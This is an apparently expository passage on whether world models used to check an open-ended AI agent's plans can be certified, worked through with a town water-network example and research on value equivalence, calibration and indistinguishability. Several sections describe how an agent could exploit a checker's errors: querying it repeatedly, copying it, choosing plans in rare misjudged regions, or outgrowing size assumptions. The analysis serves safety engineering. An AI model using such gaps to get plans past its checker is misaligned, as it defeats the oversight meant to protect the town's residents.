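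Noise can keep answers accurate for only a limited number of questions. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) describes an attack by an analyst who knows what the data look like in general but not which records are in the sample. The analyst asks questions whose accurate answers give away one record, using a technique developed to trace pirated digital content. The analyst then excludes that record from later questions and repeats the process until almost the whole sample is known, which makes it easy to find questions that get wrong answers. With n records, this takes about n³ questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) reduces the number to about n², roughly as many as the noise method can answer. If the questions are fixed in advance, n records can support almost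 exponentially many.

Both proofs apply to methods that run in a reasonable time. They assume that each record has many attributes and, like modern cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They concern the worst possible analyst, and most searches will do less damage. But Dwork and colleagues point to data science competitions, where ordinary entrants submit one model after another for scoring on the same test set. Those scores often turn out to be too high when the models are finally scored on unused data.

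The engineers could also limit what the agent learns from the checker. If the agent learns only that a plan was rejected, and stops at the first one that passes, it could have written its whole list of plans in advance. The data needed then grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. If the agent searches again every day and remembers the results, each day adds a round of search that can depend on the earlier ones. Limiting the feedback doesn't help if the agent can build a good copy of the checker and search against that. It also doesn't correct errors in the model of the pipes, because all these methods assume that the records correctly show what a plan would do.

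### When predictions change what happens

A checker can also become inaccurate because people act on its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan, so it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a million safe miles by self-driving cars may stop being good evidence of safety if human drivers get used to the cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

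Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use model θ. They judge a model by its average error on D(θ) instead of on data collected before anyone used it. The usual response to a shift is to retrain the model on new data, use it, and retrain again. If retraining eventually returns the same model, they call that model *performatively stable*.

For example, suppose the agent sets the pumps to meet forecast demand, and higher pressure makes taps and leaks run faster. Peak demand, in litres per second, is then

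actual demand = 60 + 0.5 × forecast.

A forecast of 60 produces a demand of 90. After retraining, the forecast is 90 and demand rises to 105. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 120, where they match demand. If the factor were 1.2 instead of 0.5, the forecasts would go from 60 to 132 to 218 and keep rising until something in the network failed.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Later extensions need similar conditions, according to the 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*. Even a stable model may be unsafe to use. The forecast of 120 litres per second is accurate, but the old mains may not be able to carry that much.

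The theory also covers people who change their behaviour to get a better verdict, such as loan applicants who adjust whatever the bank measures. An agent that rewrites its plans until they pass does much the same. The town might therefore hope to retrain the checker on each false pass until no more appear.

It is doubtful that the conditions for convergence hold here. A small correction to the checker can greatly change the plans it receives, because blocking the agent's favourite plan may lead it to switch to a completely different one. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same distribution of data, but an open-ended agent may learn something between uses and then respond to the same checker with different plans. Each repair still removes a known false pass. But unless something limits how far the agent's choices can shift, the engineers can't assume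 that an error rate measured before the repair will hold after it.

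## Must a model that covers every action be correct about everything?

According to one argument, purpose-relative certificates are pointless for open-ended agents. Such an agent may take any action, so the checker's model has to be right about every action. But a model that is right about every action seems to be right about everything. Adequacy for checking the agent would then be the same as global correctness, which means agreement with the world on the effect of every action in every state, for every outcome the model describes. Nobody can build a model of a town that meets this standard, so none could be certified.

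A model can be right about one consequence of every action and wrong about the rest, so the collapse argument doesn't show that a model covering every action must be correct about everything. Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked out how much such a model can get wrong.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people should distinguish between models only by the policies and outcome measures they will use them with. An outcome measure v attaches a number to each state. For a safety check, v could be 1 for every state with a burst pipe or unsafe water, and 0 for all others. The basic calculation looks one step ahead:

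T_π v(s) = Σ π(a | s) · [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ]

The outer sum runs over actions a and the inner sum over next states s′. π(a | s) is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and γ is a discount on the future. The inner sum is the average of v over the possible next states. If v is the safety measure above, this average is the probability that the next state is unsafe.

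A world model does the same calculation with p̂ in place of p. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of outcome measures if they give the same result in every state for every policy and measure in those sets. This definition is stricter than Parker's adequacy because it requires exact agreement, but both are defined relative to a stated use.

The best model for the same data can depend on what the model is used for. Suppose that five minutes after a normal reading, the pressure is still normal 90 per cent of the time, too low 9 per cent of the time and too high 1 per cent of the time. The engineers have a crude model in which the pressure stays normal with probability θ, an adjustable number, and is otherwise equally likely to be too low or too high. The usual way to fit such a model is to choose the value of θ that makes the recorded data most probable, a method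 called maximum likelihood. That gives θ = 0.90 and puts the chance of high pressure at 5 per cent, five times the true figure. Setting θ to 0.98 fits the data worse but gets the chance of high pressure right. It also puts the chance of low pressure at 1 per cent instead of 9, so it would be dangerous to use the model later to guard against contamination.

This example adapts a proof by Grimm and colleagues, who also compared the two ways of fitting a model on simple navigation, catching and pole-balancing tasks. When they limited the size of the models, those fitted for value equivalence led to better policies than those fitted by maximum likelihood.

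### How the set of adequate models shrinks

Every policy or measure that engineers add to the purpose is another condition for the model to meet, so it can rule models out but can't add any. The true model meets every condition. Including all policies and all measures therefore leaves only the true model, or none if it wasn't among the engineers' candidates. Engineers who consider only models in which a pump's flow is proportional to its speed would end up with none, because no such model is right about the reversed pump.

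A model can cover every policy by meeting one condition for each action. Suppose the pump can be off, slow or fast. In any one step, a policy can only pick one of these settings or choose among them at random. A model that gives correct one-step predictions for "always off", "always slow" and "always fast" in every state therefore gives correct one-step predictions for every policy, including those nobody has thought of. Its one-step predictions can be wrong only if the agent takes an action or reaches a state that the engineers left out.

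Suppose the network has just ten states. With three actions, there are 30 state-action pairs, and for each pair the model needs a probability for each of the ten possible next states. These probabilities add up to 1, so nine of them determine the tenth, and so the model has 30 × 9 = 270 free numbers.

If a model only has to predict correctly whether the next state is safe, each pair has to satisfy one equation. This normally fixes 30 numbers and leaves 240 free. It fixes more if some action can never lead to an unsafe state, because the model must then give every unsafe state a probability of zero. Each further independent measure fixes another 30 numbers, until nine measures fix all 270. Measures are independent if the prediction for one can't be worked out from the predictions for the others.

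| Independent measures covered | Free numbers left if the purpose covers all three actions | Free numbers left if it covers only two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 270 |
| 1 | 240 | 250 |
| 2 | 210 | 230 |
| 9 | 0 | 90 |

Grimm and colleagues prove a general upper bound in their Proposition 2. With S states, A actions, m independent policies and k independent measures, the number of free numbers left is at most

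S × (S × A − m × k).

For ten states and three actions, all covered, the bound is 270 after one measure, 30 after nine and zero after ten. It is looser than the figures in the table because the proof does not use the fact that each set of probabilities adds up to 1.

Covering every action therefore does not make a model globally correct. In this example, a model can be right about the immediate danger of every action in every state while 240 of its 270 numbers remain free. Covering every action and every outcome measure forces global correctness. The right-hand column shows that covering every measure is not enough if the purpose leaves out an action, because 90 numbers then stay free.

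### Outcomes over a whole day

One safety rule requires more of a model than it seems to, because a checker has to judge plans that last many steps. To predict whether the network will stay safe for two steps, the model must correctly predict which safe state comes next, since some safe states are closer to danger. A nearly empty tank, for example, breaks no rule now but may run dry within minutes. The chance of staying safe for one more step therefore becomes a second outcome measure. A third step may add another measure, and so may a different plan. A single safety rule can generate nine independent measures this way, which would fix all 270 numbers after all.

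A model that covers every action does not always have to be correct about everything. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) study models that only need to be right about long-run results. Two models are *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies if they agree on the value of each policy from every starting state. A policy's value is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards discounted. If the reward is −1 at the step when something first goes wrong and 0 at every other step, the value is minus the probability of failure, apart from the discount. Engineers no longer have to list outcome measures, because the policies and the reward determine them. Many models can meet this standard, even when the set includes all policies.

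Suppose the ten states are five conditions of the water network, each combined with a high or a low electricity price. The price doesn't affect the water, and all the covered policies ignore it. A model that predicts the five conditions correctly therefore gets the value of each of these policies right. Those correct predictions fix four numbers for each of the 30 pairs, or 120 in all. The other 150 describe what the price does, and they can all be wrong. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that a model may give arbitrary behaviour to any feature that doesn't affect the value of the covered policies.

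Errors about relevant features can also cancel. In one experiment, an agent had to navigate four connected rooms on a grid. One of the proper value equivalent models often moved the agent diagonally, which the real grid did not allow, yet the values computed from the model were still correct. Parker accepted cancelling errors when the context of use is fixed. In this experiment the context is very wide, because the errors cancel under every policy.

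A model that is proper value equivalent for all policies ranks them all correctly, so the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. An agent that searches for weaknesses then has no false ranking to exploit, even if the model is wrong about much of the world. But covering all policies is hard. It is enough to cover those that always take the same action in a given state, but with only ten states and three actions there are already 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them. Grimm and colleagues point out that leaving out one policy can break the guarantee, because the model may be wrong about that policy and it may be the only best one. When the model is used to check an agent, the omitted policy could be a disastrous one that the model rates as safe.

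Existing systems fall far short of this coverage. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari games, plans using a learned model. Grimm and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, its training reduces a bound on the model's error for one policy, its current one. When they also trained a version of MuZero on the values of its past policies, its median score across 57 Atari games improved slightly.

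### More capable agents leave less to ignore

The electricity price was irrelevant only because the policies ignored it. If the town's manager starts running the pumps faster when electricity is cheap, the price affects the pressure, and a model that is wrong about the price will also be wrong about the pressure. New actions can also make previously irrelevant things matter. Once the manager signs a contract that lets the supplier cut the power, the model has to predict what the supplier will do. In both cases the safety rule is still only about pressure and chlorine.

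Grimm and colleagues do not discuss growing agents, but their result suggests that the more capable an agent is, the fewer features its model can safely get wrong. A model may be wrong about a feature only if no covered policy makes that feature matter, and each new sensor, skill or legal power adds to the policies an agent can carry out. For the scheduler, with its five fixed pump schedules, the model can ignore the price, the suppliers and the whole internet. For a manager that writes code and negotiates contracts, the model may be able to ignore only a few details, such as the colour of the pump-house door.

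The collapse argument is right that an open-ended agent moves the requirements closer to global correctness, even if nobody changes the specification. How much closer depends on which parts of the world the agent can observe or affect.

### What competent agents must have learned

A second group of theorems shows that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of tasks must have learned an accurate model of its surroundings. If the same were true of checkers, a checker that handled every plan would need an accurate model too.

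*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives goals made up of n sub-goals in a fixed order, where n is the goal's *depth*. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The paper assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other.

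The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a pump fails to start 30 per cent of the time. The agent has to start it 100 times and can choose between two ways to succeed: "at most r failures" or "more than r failures". Its first action shows which one it is aiming for. A perfect agent chooses "more than r" while r is below 30 and "at most r" from 30 upwards, so the point where it switches reveals the 30 per cent. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that if P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

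|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

An agent that fails on 10 per cent of goals up to depth 101 can be used to estimate a transition probability of one half to within 0.075. Making that error ten times smaller would require an agent that can handle goals about a hundred times as deep. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned an accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals.

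The bound is much less informative about rare events. If a pump start has a one in 10,000 chance of bursting a pipe, an estimate of that chance recovered from the same agent at depth 101 could be off by 0.0015, which is 15 times the chance itself. The possible error would fall to the size of the probability only at a depth of about 22,000. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents, and those that plan only a limited number of steps ahead, need not learn some rare transitions. These may be the ones that matter most for safety.

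Short-sighted agents may not need to learn any of the transition probabilities. A second theorem covers agents that are perfect at goals they must reach on the next step. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work, so its choices place no useful limit on those probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The estimated transition probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and the average error shrank as the agents handled deeper goals, at roughly the rate in the formula. This suggests that good average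 performance can be enough to get accurate estimates on average, at least in a small world.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that made every choice by tossing a coin would still achieve at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Estimates are somewhat less precise for agents that may act at random. For a transition with a probability of one half, goals up to depth 201 and an agent with a 10 per cent failure rate, the probability can be estimated to within 0.079 if the agent may act at random, compared with 0.053 if it may not. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are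 enough to recover the model, so the theorem also applies to less general agents.

Cifuentes's extension to agents that can't fully see their surroundings is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals are still about the real states and have no time limit, so the agent can act at random until the required events have happened. It only has to identify in advance which alternative is more likely. He notes that if the goals were about what the agent observes, it might not need the true probabilities, and that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

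*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that must cope with changes in their surroundings rather than new goals. Suppose an agent decides how many repair crews to put on call each night. Frost and high pressure cause bursts, and bursts cause complaints. The agent's score, or *utility*, depends on the number of crews and the number of bursts. If the agent makes the best decision after every local intervention, such as holding the pressure at a set level, and after every random mixture of such interventions, then its decisions almost always reveal the complete causal model of frost, pressure and bursts. They need not reveal anything about complaints, because complaints do not affect the utility.

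The theorem therefore identifies only the direct and indirect causes of the utility. There are rare exceptions, such as a factor that makes the outcome more variable without changing the average utility. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and some weak causal links may be missing. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the surroundings that determine its utility. This assumption holds for putting crews on call, which doesn't stop pipes from bursting, but not for running the pumps.

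### From agents to checkers

These theorems are about competent agents, and a checker doesn't choose actions. The 2025 theorem would apply to a checker only if someone could use the checker to find a nearly best plan for each goal in the proof, by asking it to compare plans and taking the one it rates highest. The checker and the search together would then be a competent agent, and their choices would reveal an accurate model. But this wouldn't work with a checker that only passes or rejects plans under one safety rule, because it might pass both "at most 30 failed starts" and "more than 30 failed starts" without indicating which is more likely.

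The theorem's assumptions about the world also fit safety problems poorly. No series of actions leads back from a state in which people have died of contaminated water. And the manager's replacing the valves can change the transition probabilities that the theorem treats as fixed.

The theorems do suggest that an agent may have a more accurate world model than its checker. A manager that reliably achieves long and varied goals in the water network must have learned the common transitions accurately, even if the engineers have not. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the agent's model and using it to improve safety, but engineers would then need a reason to trust the extracted model.

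### Two gaps in the collapse argument

The collapse argument fails as a general proof, because a model that covers every action needs to be correct only about the outcomes that matter for the purpose. An open-ended agent can make more and more of the world matter, but even if it eventually made everything matter, the argument would still have two gaps.

Value equivalence requires exact agreement, but in practice a town can accept predictions that are close enough. An exact requirement fixes a number in the model, while a tolerance only confines it to a range, so all 270 numbers can still vary somewhat however many measures the purpose covers. Grimm and colleagues left the theory of approximate value equivalence for future work, but the simulation lemma gives an idea of how much the numbers could vary. It limits the error in a plan's predicted failure rate to nδ, where n is the number of steps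 and δ is the model's worst one-step error. Suppose the town allows an error of 0.005 percentage points over a day of 288 steps, which is half the failure rate that its specification permits. The lemma guarantees that accuracy only if δ is below about one in 5.8 million.

So in the worst case, a tolerance means the model must be very nearly correct rather than fully correct. This refutes the claim that only the true model will do, but it hardly helps engineers who have to demonstrate such accuracy by testing. The tolerance helps more where errors have little effect on safety, since the model can then be much less accurate.

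**A model can be safe for every action without being correct about every action, because safety requires only that it never understates danger.** For example, a model that predicts a burst pipe for every plan covers every action and is wrong about most of them, but it never approves a dangerous plan. Such a model would be useless, because the agent could never do anything.

A less extreme model might only exaggerate the friction in the water main. Suppose the true pressure loss is q² metres, where q is the flow, and the model predicts 1.2 × q². If the pressure at the pumping station is 50 metres and the flow is 3, the model predicts 39.2 metres in town when the true figure is 41. At a flow of 6, it predicts 6.8 metres instead of 14. The predicted pressure is too low whenever water is flowing, so if the model has the flow right, a check that uses it will never pass a plan that lets the pressure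 fall below the limit of 20 metres.

The same exaggeration is dangerous at the upper limit of 70 metres. If the station pumps at 80 metres and the flow is 3, the town gets 71 metres, but the model predicts 69.2 and the checker passes the plan. If a model predicts a single pressure, always predicting too low or always too high is unsafe at one of the limits. A model can err on the safe side of both by predicting a range of pressures, because the checker can then require the whole range to lie between 20 and 70 metres.

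## Can the purpose be made broad enough in advance?

Engineers who can't list an agent's future plans could certify their model for a class of uses large enough to include those plans. Machine learning researchers have found several ways to do this with models that are wrong about much of the world. Each method lets engineers specify something after building the model, such as the goal or how much a mistake matters, but requires them to fix something else beforehand.

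### Data for any later goal

An agent that learns by trial and error usually collects data for one goal, and may need new data if the goal changes. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the work into two phases. First the agent explores without a goal and records what happens. Then someone gives it a goal, stated as a reward for each action in each state, and it has to find a nearly best policy from the records alone. The paper's guarantee of a nearly best policy holds for any number of goals, even if someone chooses each one after seeing the results for the last.

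The agent explores by taking each state in turn as its goal, with a reward only for reaching it, and learning policies that often get there. It then runs these policies for many episodes, choosing its action at random when it is due to arrive. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, no policy takes any kind of step more than 2SAH times as often as it occurs in the records, except in states that every policy is very unlikely to reach. Those states hardly affect the average reward, so Jin and colleagues can ignore them. Unlike the operators' logs, these records therefore give a finite coverage factor for every policy. The factor may still be large, since 2SAH is about 1.7 million for 1,000 states, three pump settings and a day of 288 steps.

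If ε is the loss of reward that the engineers can tolerate, the number of episodes needed for one known goal grows with

S × A × H² / ε².

Jin and colleagues prove that covering every goal takes at least about

S² × A × H² / ε²,

and their method comes close to this, although its cost rises faster with H. Leaving the goal open therefore multiplies the data by about S. This fits the count for the ten-state network, where covering every outcome measure fixed nine times as many numbers as covering one.

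With 1,000 states, the factor is about 1,000. Suppose the town has three pump settings, treats each day as an episode and tolerates a loss of a tenth of the maximum reward. Without constants and logarithms, the estimate is 300,000 days, or about 820 years, for one goal and about 820,000 years for all goals. Such experiments would also be unsafe on the real network, because an agent that tries to reach every state will try to reach those with burst pipes.

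A fixed list of goals takes much less data to cover. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an algorithm for N goals, a setting also called task-agnostic exploration. The data it needs grows with S × A × log N. For a million goals, log N is about 14, which is much smaller than the extra factor of S when there are 1,000 states.

If the town could do enough exploration, it could rewrite its specification as often as it liked, and the data would cover every plan made from the three pump settings, as long as the states and actions stayed the same. The manager's fast-closing valves are a new action, and its electricity contract adds states in which the supplier has cut the power. Even without such changes, there can be too many states to cover. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) considers simulators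 that match the real course of events under every policy in a class, which makes them suitable for any reward. It calls this infeasible when the number of states is large or infinite, and recommends fitting the simulator to the decisions people will make with it.

### Calibration within groups

A checker may need only the probability that a plan fails, not the probability of every next state. Guarantees for this narrower purpose are easier to obtain, and many of them rely on a property called *multicalibration*.

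Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 plans a 10 per cent chance of letting the pressure fall too low, and 100 of them do. The model is calibrated, because events it gives a 10 per cent chance happen 10 per cent of the time, but the failures are not spread evenly across the plans.

| Plans | Number | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank at midday | 200 | 20 | 60 |
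| Do not | 800 | 80 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and co-workers introduced it in 2018 to protect groups of people from unfair predictions. If p(x) is the predicted chance that plan x fails, then for every value v that the model predicts and every group G on the list,

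Pr(x fails | p(x) = v and x is in G) ≈ v.

With midday filling on the list, the model has to predict 30 per cent for the first row and 5 per cent for the second. Suppose midday filling always fails on hot days and never on cool ones, and 60 of the 200 days were hot. The 30 per cent prediction is then wrong for all 200 plans, but the model remains multicalibrated until someone adds hot days to the list.

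### One prediction for many users

People who use the same prediction may have different thresholds for acting on it. Suppose that sending out a repair crew costs £1,000 and prevents all damage. If a failure would cost £20,000, the crew is worth sending whenever the chance of failure is above 5 per cent. If a failure would cost £5,000, the threshold is 20 per cent. A model that has learned only to answer whether the chance is above 5 per cent is of little use in the second case.

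In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) proposed training one predictor for a whole class of *loss functions*, which measure how bad each action is for each outcome. A predictor is an *omnipredictor* for a class of loss functions and a class of simple decision rules if, for every loss function in the first class, its predictions can be converted, without new data, into actions that do almost as well on average as the best of the simple rules. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a predictor that is multicalibrated for the simple rules is an omnipredictor for almost all convex losses, which are roughly those where the penalty never levels off as an action moves away from the best one. The result can fail for other losses and for somewhat larger classes of rules.

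This breadth requires surprisingly little data. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) studies losses that people minimise by reporting true probabilities, and finds that covering them all takes hardly more data than covering one. In *Panprediction*, Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025) add a range of tasks, such as predicting for different groups, and show that even infinitely many losses and tasks can be as easy to cover as one under mild assumptions. There is no extra factor of S here because the outcome is yes or no, so a single probability is enough for every user. Results for more than two outcomes are recent, according to *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026).

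The main weakness for a checker is that an omnipredictor is guaranteed only to do as well as the best of the simple rules. If those rules use only the tank level and the time of day, none of them can predict the surge from a fast-closing valve, so the omnipredictor could miss every such surge and still meet the guarantee.

### Predictions that no test can tell from reality

*Outcome indistinguishability* compares a model with the world instead of with other rules. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a medical board that receives patients' files, each with an outcome that is either real or drawn at random from a model's predictions. The model meets the standard if, for every test A in a chosen class,

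| Pr(A accepts a real case) − Pr(A accepts a simulated case) | ≤ ε.

The required model size depends on how much information the tests can access. In the table, s is the size of the tests and d is the length of a case's description. The table omits constants, including those in the exponents.

| What a test sees besides the case and its outcome | Size of model that is enough |
|---|---|
| Nothing | s / ε² |
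| The model's prediction for that case | s / ε² |
| Its predictions for up to q cases of the tester's choice | s × q^(1/ε²) |
| The model's complete code | d^(2^(1/ε²)) |

The second row is essentially multicalibration. None of these sizes depends on how complicated the real world is, because the model only has to satisfy the tests. Dwork and colleagues build the model by repeated repair. They find a test that distinguishes the model from reality, adjust the predictions so that it no longer does, and repeat. Each repair brings the predictions closer to the truth by some minimum amount, so about 1/ε² repairs are enough. In the third row, each repaired model may have to contain q copies of the one before, which is why the size grows exponentially with the number of repairs. With q = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. Dwork and colleagues also show that a large amount of computation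 is probably unavoidable at this level, assuming that a well-known counting problem is as hard as it seems.

An agent that can try out plans on the checker falls under the third row, and one that has a copy of it falls under the fourth. The guarantees that are easiest to obtain therefore apply to the agents least able to search for errors.

A model can also pass every test and still be wrong, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, half of all cases are certain to have some outcome and the other half are certain not to, but no test in the class can distinguish the two groups. A model that predicts a probability of one half for every case will pass. That may not matter to people who can't distinguish the groups either. But an agent with a better sensor or more computing power might be able to, and could propose only the plans that are certain to fail.

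### Users with only a few choices

Calibration becomes harder when there are many possible outcomes. If a model spreads its probabilities over 20 outcomes in steps of 10 per cent, it can make about 20 million different predictions, and checking full calibration takes data on each prediction it actually makes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by limiting how many actions each user can choose from. A user with K actions only needs to know which action a prediction favours, so for that user the possible predictions fall into at most K regions. The predictions then only need to be right on average within each region.

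They call a model *decision calibrated* for K actions if, for every loss function with K actions and every decision rule that is best for some such loss,

average loss according to the model = average loss in reality.

Users then know in advance what loss to expect, and no other rule in the class would serve them better than acting on the predictions. The data needed grows as a power of K, 1/ε and the number of outcomes, whereas the data needed for full calibration can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. The forecaster announces the class of losses, and users check whether theirs belongs to it.

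Zhao and colleagues tested the method on images of seven types of skin lesion, using 500 random loss functions with three actions each. The method narrowed the gap between expected and actual losses, on average and for the worst of the 500. The gains were smaller on photographs with up to 1,000 categories.

This seems to suit an open-ended agent, because a checker can only pass or reject a plan, however inventive the manager becomes. The guarantee also covers the error that matters to a checker. If the model predicts only whether a plan will fail, the share of submitted plans that pass and then fail must be within ε of the predicted share. But the guarantee holds only on average over the plans used for calibration, and the manager can submit a different mix. Zhao and colleagues also warn that it doesn't cover individual decisions.

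### When the mix of cases changes

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how much such a change can matter. They used a published world model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will show next, and 192 recorded movements of a real arm. From a sample made up mostly of small movements, they calculated the margin of error that would contain the true result 90 per cent of the time. When they changed the mix to mostly large movements but kept the same model and robot, that margin contained the true result only 55 per cent of the time.

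Giving more weight to the movements that were more common in the new mix brought the figure back to about 91 per cent. This correction requires a sample of the new policy's actions, but not their results. A town could therefore collect the manager's proposals and adjust the certificate before carrying any of them out. However, a few heavily weighted records then largely determine the result. In the experiment, the 500 weighted records were only as informative as about 73 equally weighted ones. The method also fails if the new policy does something that never occurs in the data.

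A decision can also change the outcome, as when a forecast of demand affects how much water people use. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) extends omniprediction to this setting. Its model predicts the outcome for each case under each possible decision, so it can serve users with opposite aims, such as one who wants an outcome to happen and one who wants to prevent it. To train the model, people have to assign decisions at random, much as the town's operators chose the scheduler's pump schedules by lot. The amount of data needed grows with the number of possible decisions but only logarithmically with the number of losses and rules.

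Kim and Perdomo assume that decisions don't affect which cases come up later, which excludes a contract signed today that changes the state of the network tomorrow. They can allow for changes in the mix of cases due to other causes, provided the engineers choose the range of possible changes in advance.

Work on sequential prediction does not assume a fixed mix. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (2025) belongs to a line of research in which one series of forecasts serves many decision makers, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. Each decision maker's average *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best rule in a chosen class, shrinks as the series goes on. Such a guarantee suits an open-ended agent better than one for a fixed population, because the forecaster keeps learning from whatever happens.

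A regret guarantee is still poor protection against rare disasters. Suppose total regret grows with the square root of the number of plans, and each failure counts as one. After 10,000 plans the average regret is 1 per cent, but that allows 100 more failures than the best rule would have. The forecaster also learns from outcomes, but nobody sees the outcome of a plan that the checker rejected. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) describes how to construct the right groups for any set of losses and decision rules, but somebody still has to supply that set first.

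All these methods offer something between a certificate for one purpose and a guarantee of global correctness. If the manager could use only pumps and valves the engineers had listed, decision calibration with randomised trials might support a certificate far broader than any list of plans. But a manager that can also buy parts and sign contracts may act outside whatever class the engineers chose.

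### Every test up to a given size

The engineers could reply that they can include every test that a computation of limited size could carry out, so they don't have to guess which tests matter. Computer scientists often describe such computations as circuits, networks of simple logic gates, and measure their size by counting the gates. If the manager's program fits within the limit, these tests include one for every pattern in the model's errors that the manager could detect. The engineers then need to know only how large the manager's program is.

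Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in a 2009 paper that such models exist. For a given ε, a model only a constant factor larger than the tests can satisfy all tests of a given size, however complicated reality is. But the model may have to be larger than the agent it checks, and this seemed inevitable because there were several published arguments for it.

*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows a way round it. If the engineers let the size limit depend on the system they are modelling, there is always some size s at which a model no larger than s satisfies tests far larger than itself, for instance up to s¹⁰⁰. Dwork and Tankala call such a model a *supersimulator*. The theorem gives only a range in which s lies. For tests up to s¹⁰⁰ and ε = 0.1, the range runs from n, the number of bits in a case's description, to about n^(10³⁰⁰).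 Even if n is only 10, the upper end is a one followed by 10³⁰⁰ zeros. A suitable model may be much smaller than that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one small enough to build.

Finding the model is also a problem. The simplest way to look for a test it fails is to try them all, but a test circuit of only 100 gates can be wired in more than 10²⁰⁰ ways.

The reply also leaves a gap unrelated to the size of the tests. Indistinguishability allows an error of ε on cases drawn at random, so the model can be wrong about every plan in a group that makes up less than ε of those cases without any test detecting it. With ε = 0.1, the model could be wrong about nearly a tenth of all plans. The engineers could reduce ε to one in a million, but even the smallest model size given by the table's formulas would then be 10¹² times the size of the tests. An agent that searches for plans could still choose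 one from the remaining millionth, where the model may be wrong.

Finally, the limit on size is a prediction that the agent will stay within it. A manager that can write code and sign contracts can also rent more computers, so it may outgrow a limit that was generous when the engineers set it.

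## Can a model that overstates danger replace an accurate one?

Methods for broadening a model's purpose try to keep its predictions accurate over more uses. Engineers can also give up some accuracy and build a conservative envelope, a model that gives a set of possible outcomes for each action, meant to contain everything that could really happen. If the set does contain the real outcome, then proving that every outcome in the set is safe also proves that the real one is, however inaccurate the model is in other ways.

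Suppose the water in the town's tank is at 6 metres and must not rise above 10, and the agent plans its pumping in whole hours. The engineers forecast that pumping will raise the level by 0.8 metres an hour. The table shows the highest level, in metres, possible under this forecast and under each of three envelopes.

| Rise per hour in the model | After 1 hour | After 3 hours | After 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
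| 0.8 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 to 1.2 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 to 3 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| 0.5 to 5 | 11 | 21 | 26 |

A checker that relies on the forecast passes a four-hour plan. If customers use little water and the level rises by 1.1 metres an hour, the tank reaches 10.4 metres, so the checker was wrong to pass the plan. A checker that uses the envelope of 0.5 to 1.2 metres an hour rejects the four-hour plan but passes a three-hour one. To cover unfamiliar actions, such as running a pump that the agent has just bought, the engineers might widen the envelope to 3 metres an hour, and then only one-hour plans pass. At 5 metres an hour, no plan passes.

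Rejecting every plan can be dangerous. Suppose the tank must also hold at least 7 metres by evening, in case of fire. With the envelope of 0.5 to 1.2, the three-hour plan ends between 7.5 and 9.6 metres and meets both rules. With 0.5 to 3, one hour of pumping might leave the tank at 6.5 metres, which is too low, and two hours might take it to 12, which is too high. No plan passes, but if the pump stays off, the tank is certain to be below 7 metres by evening.

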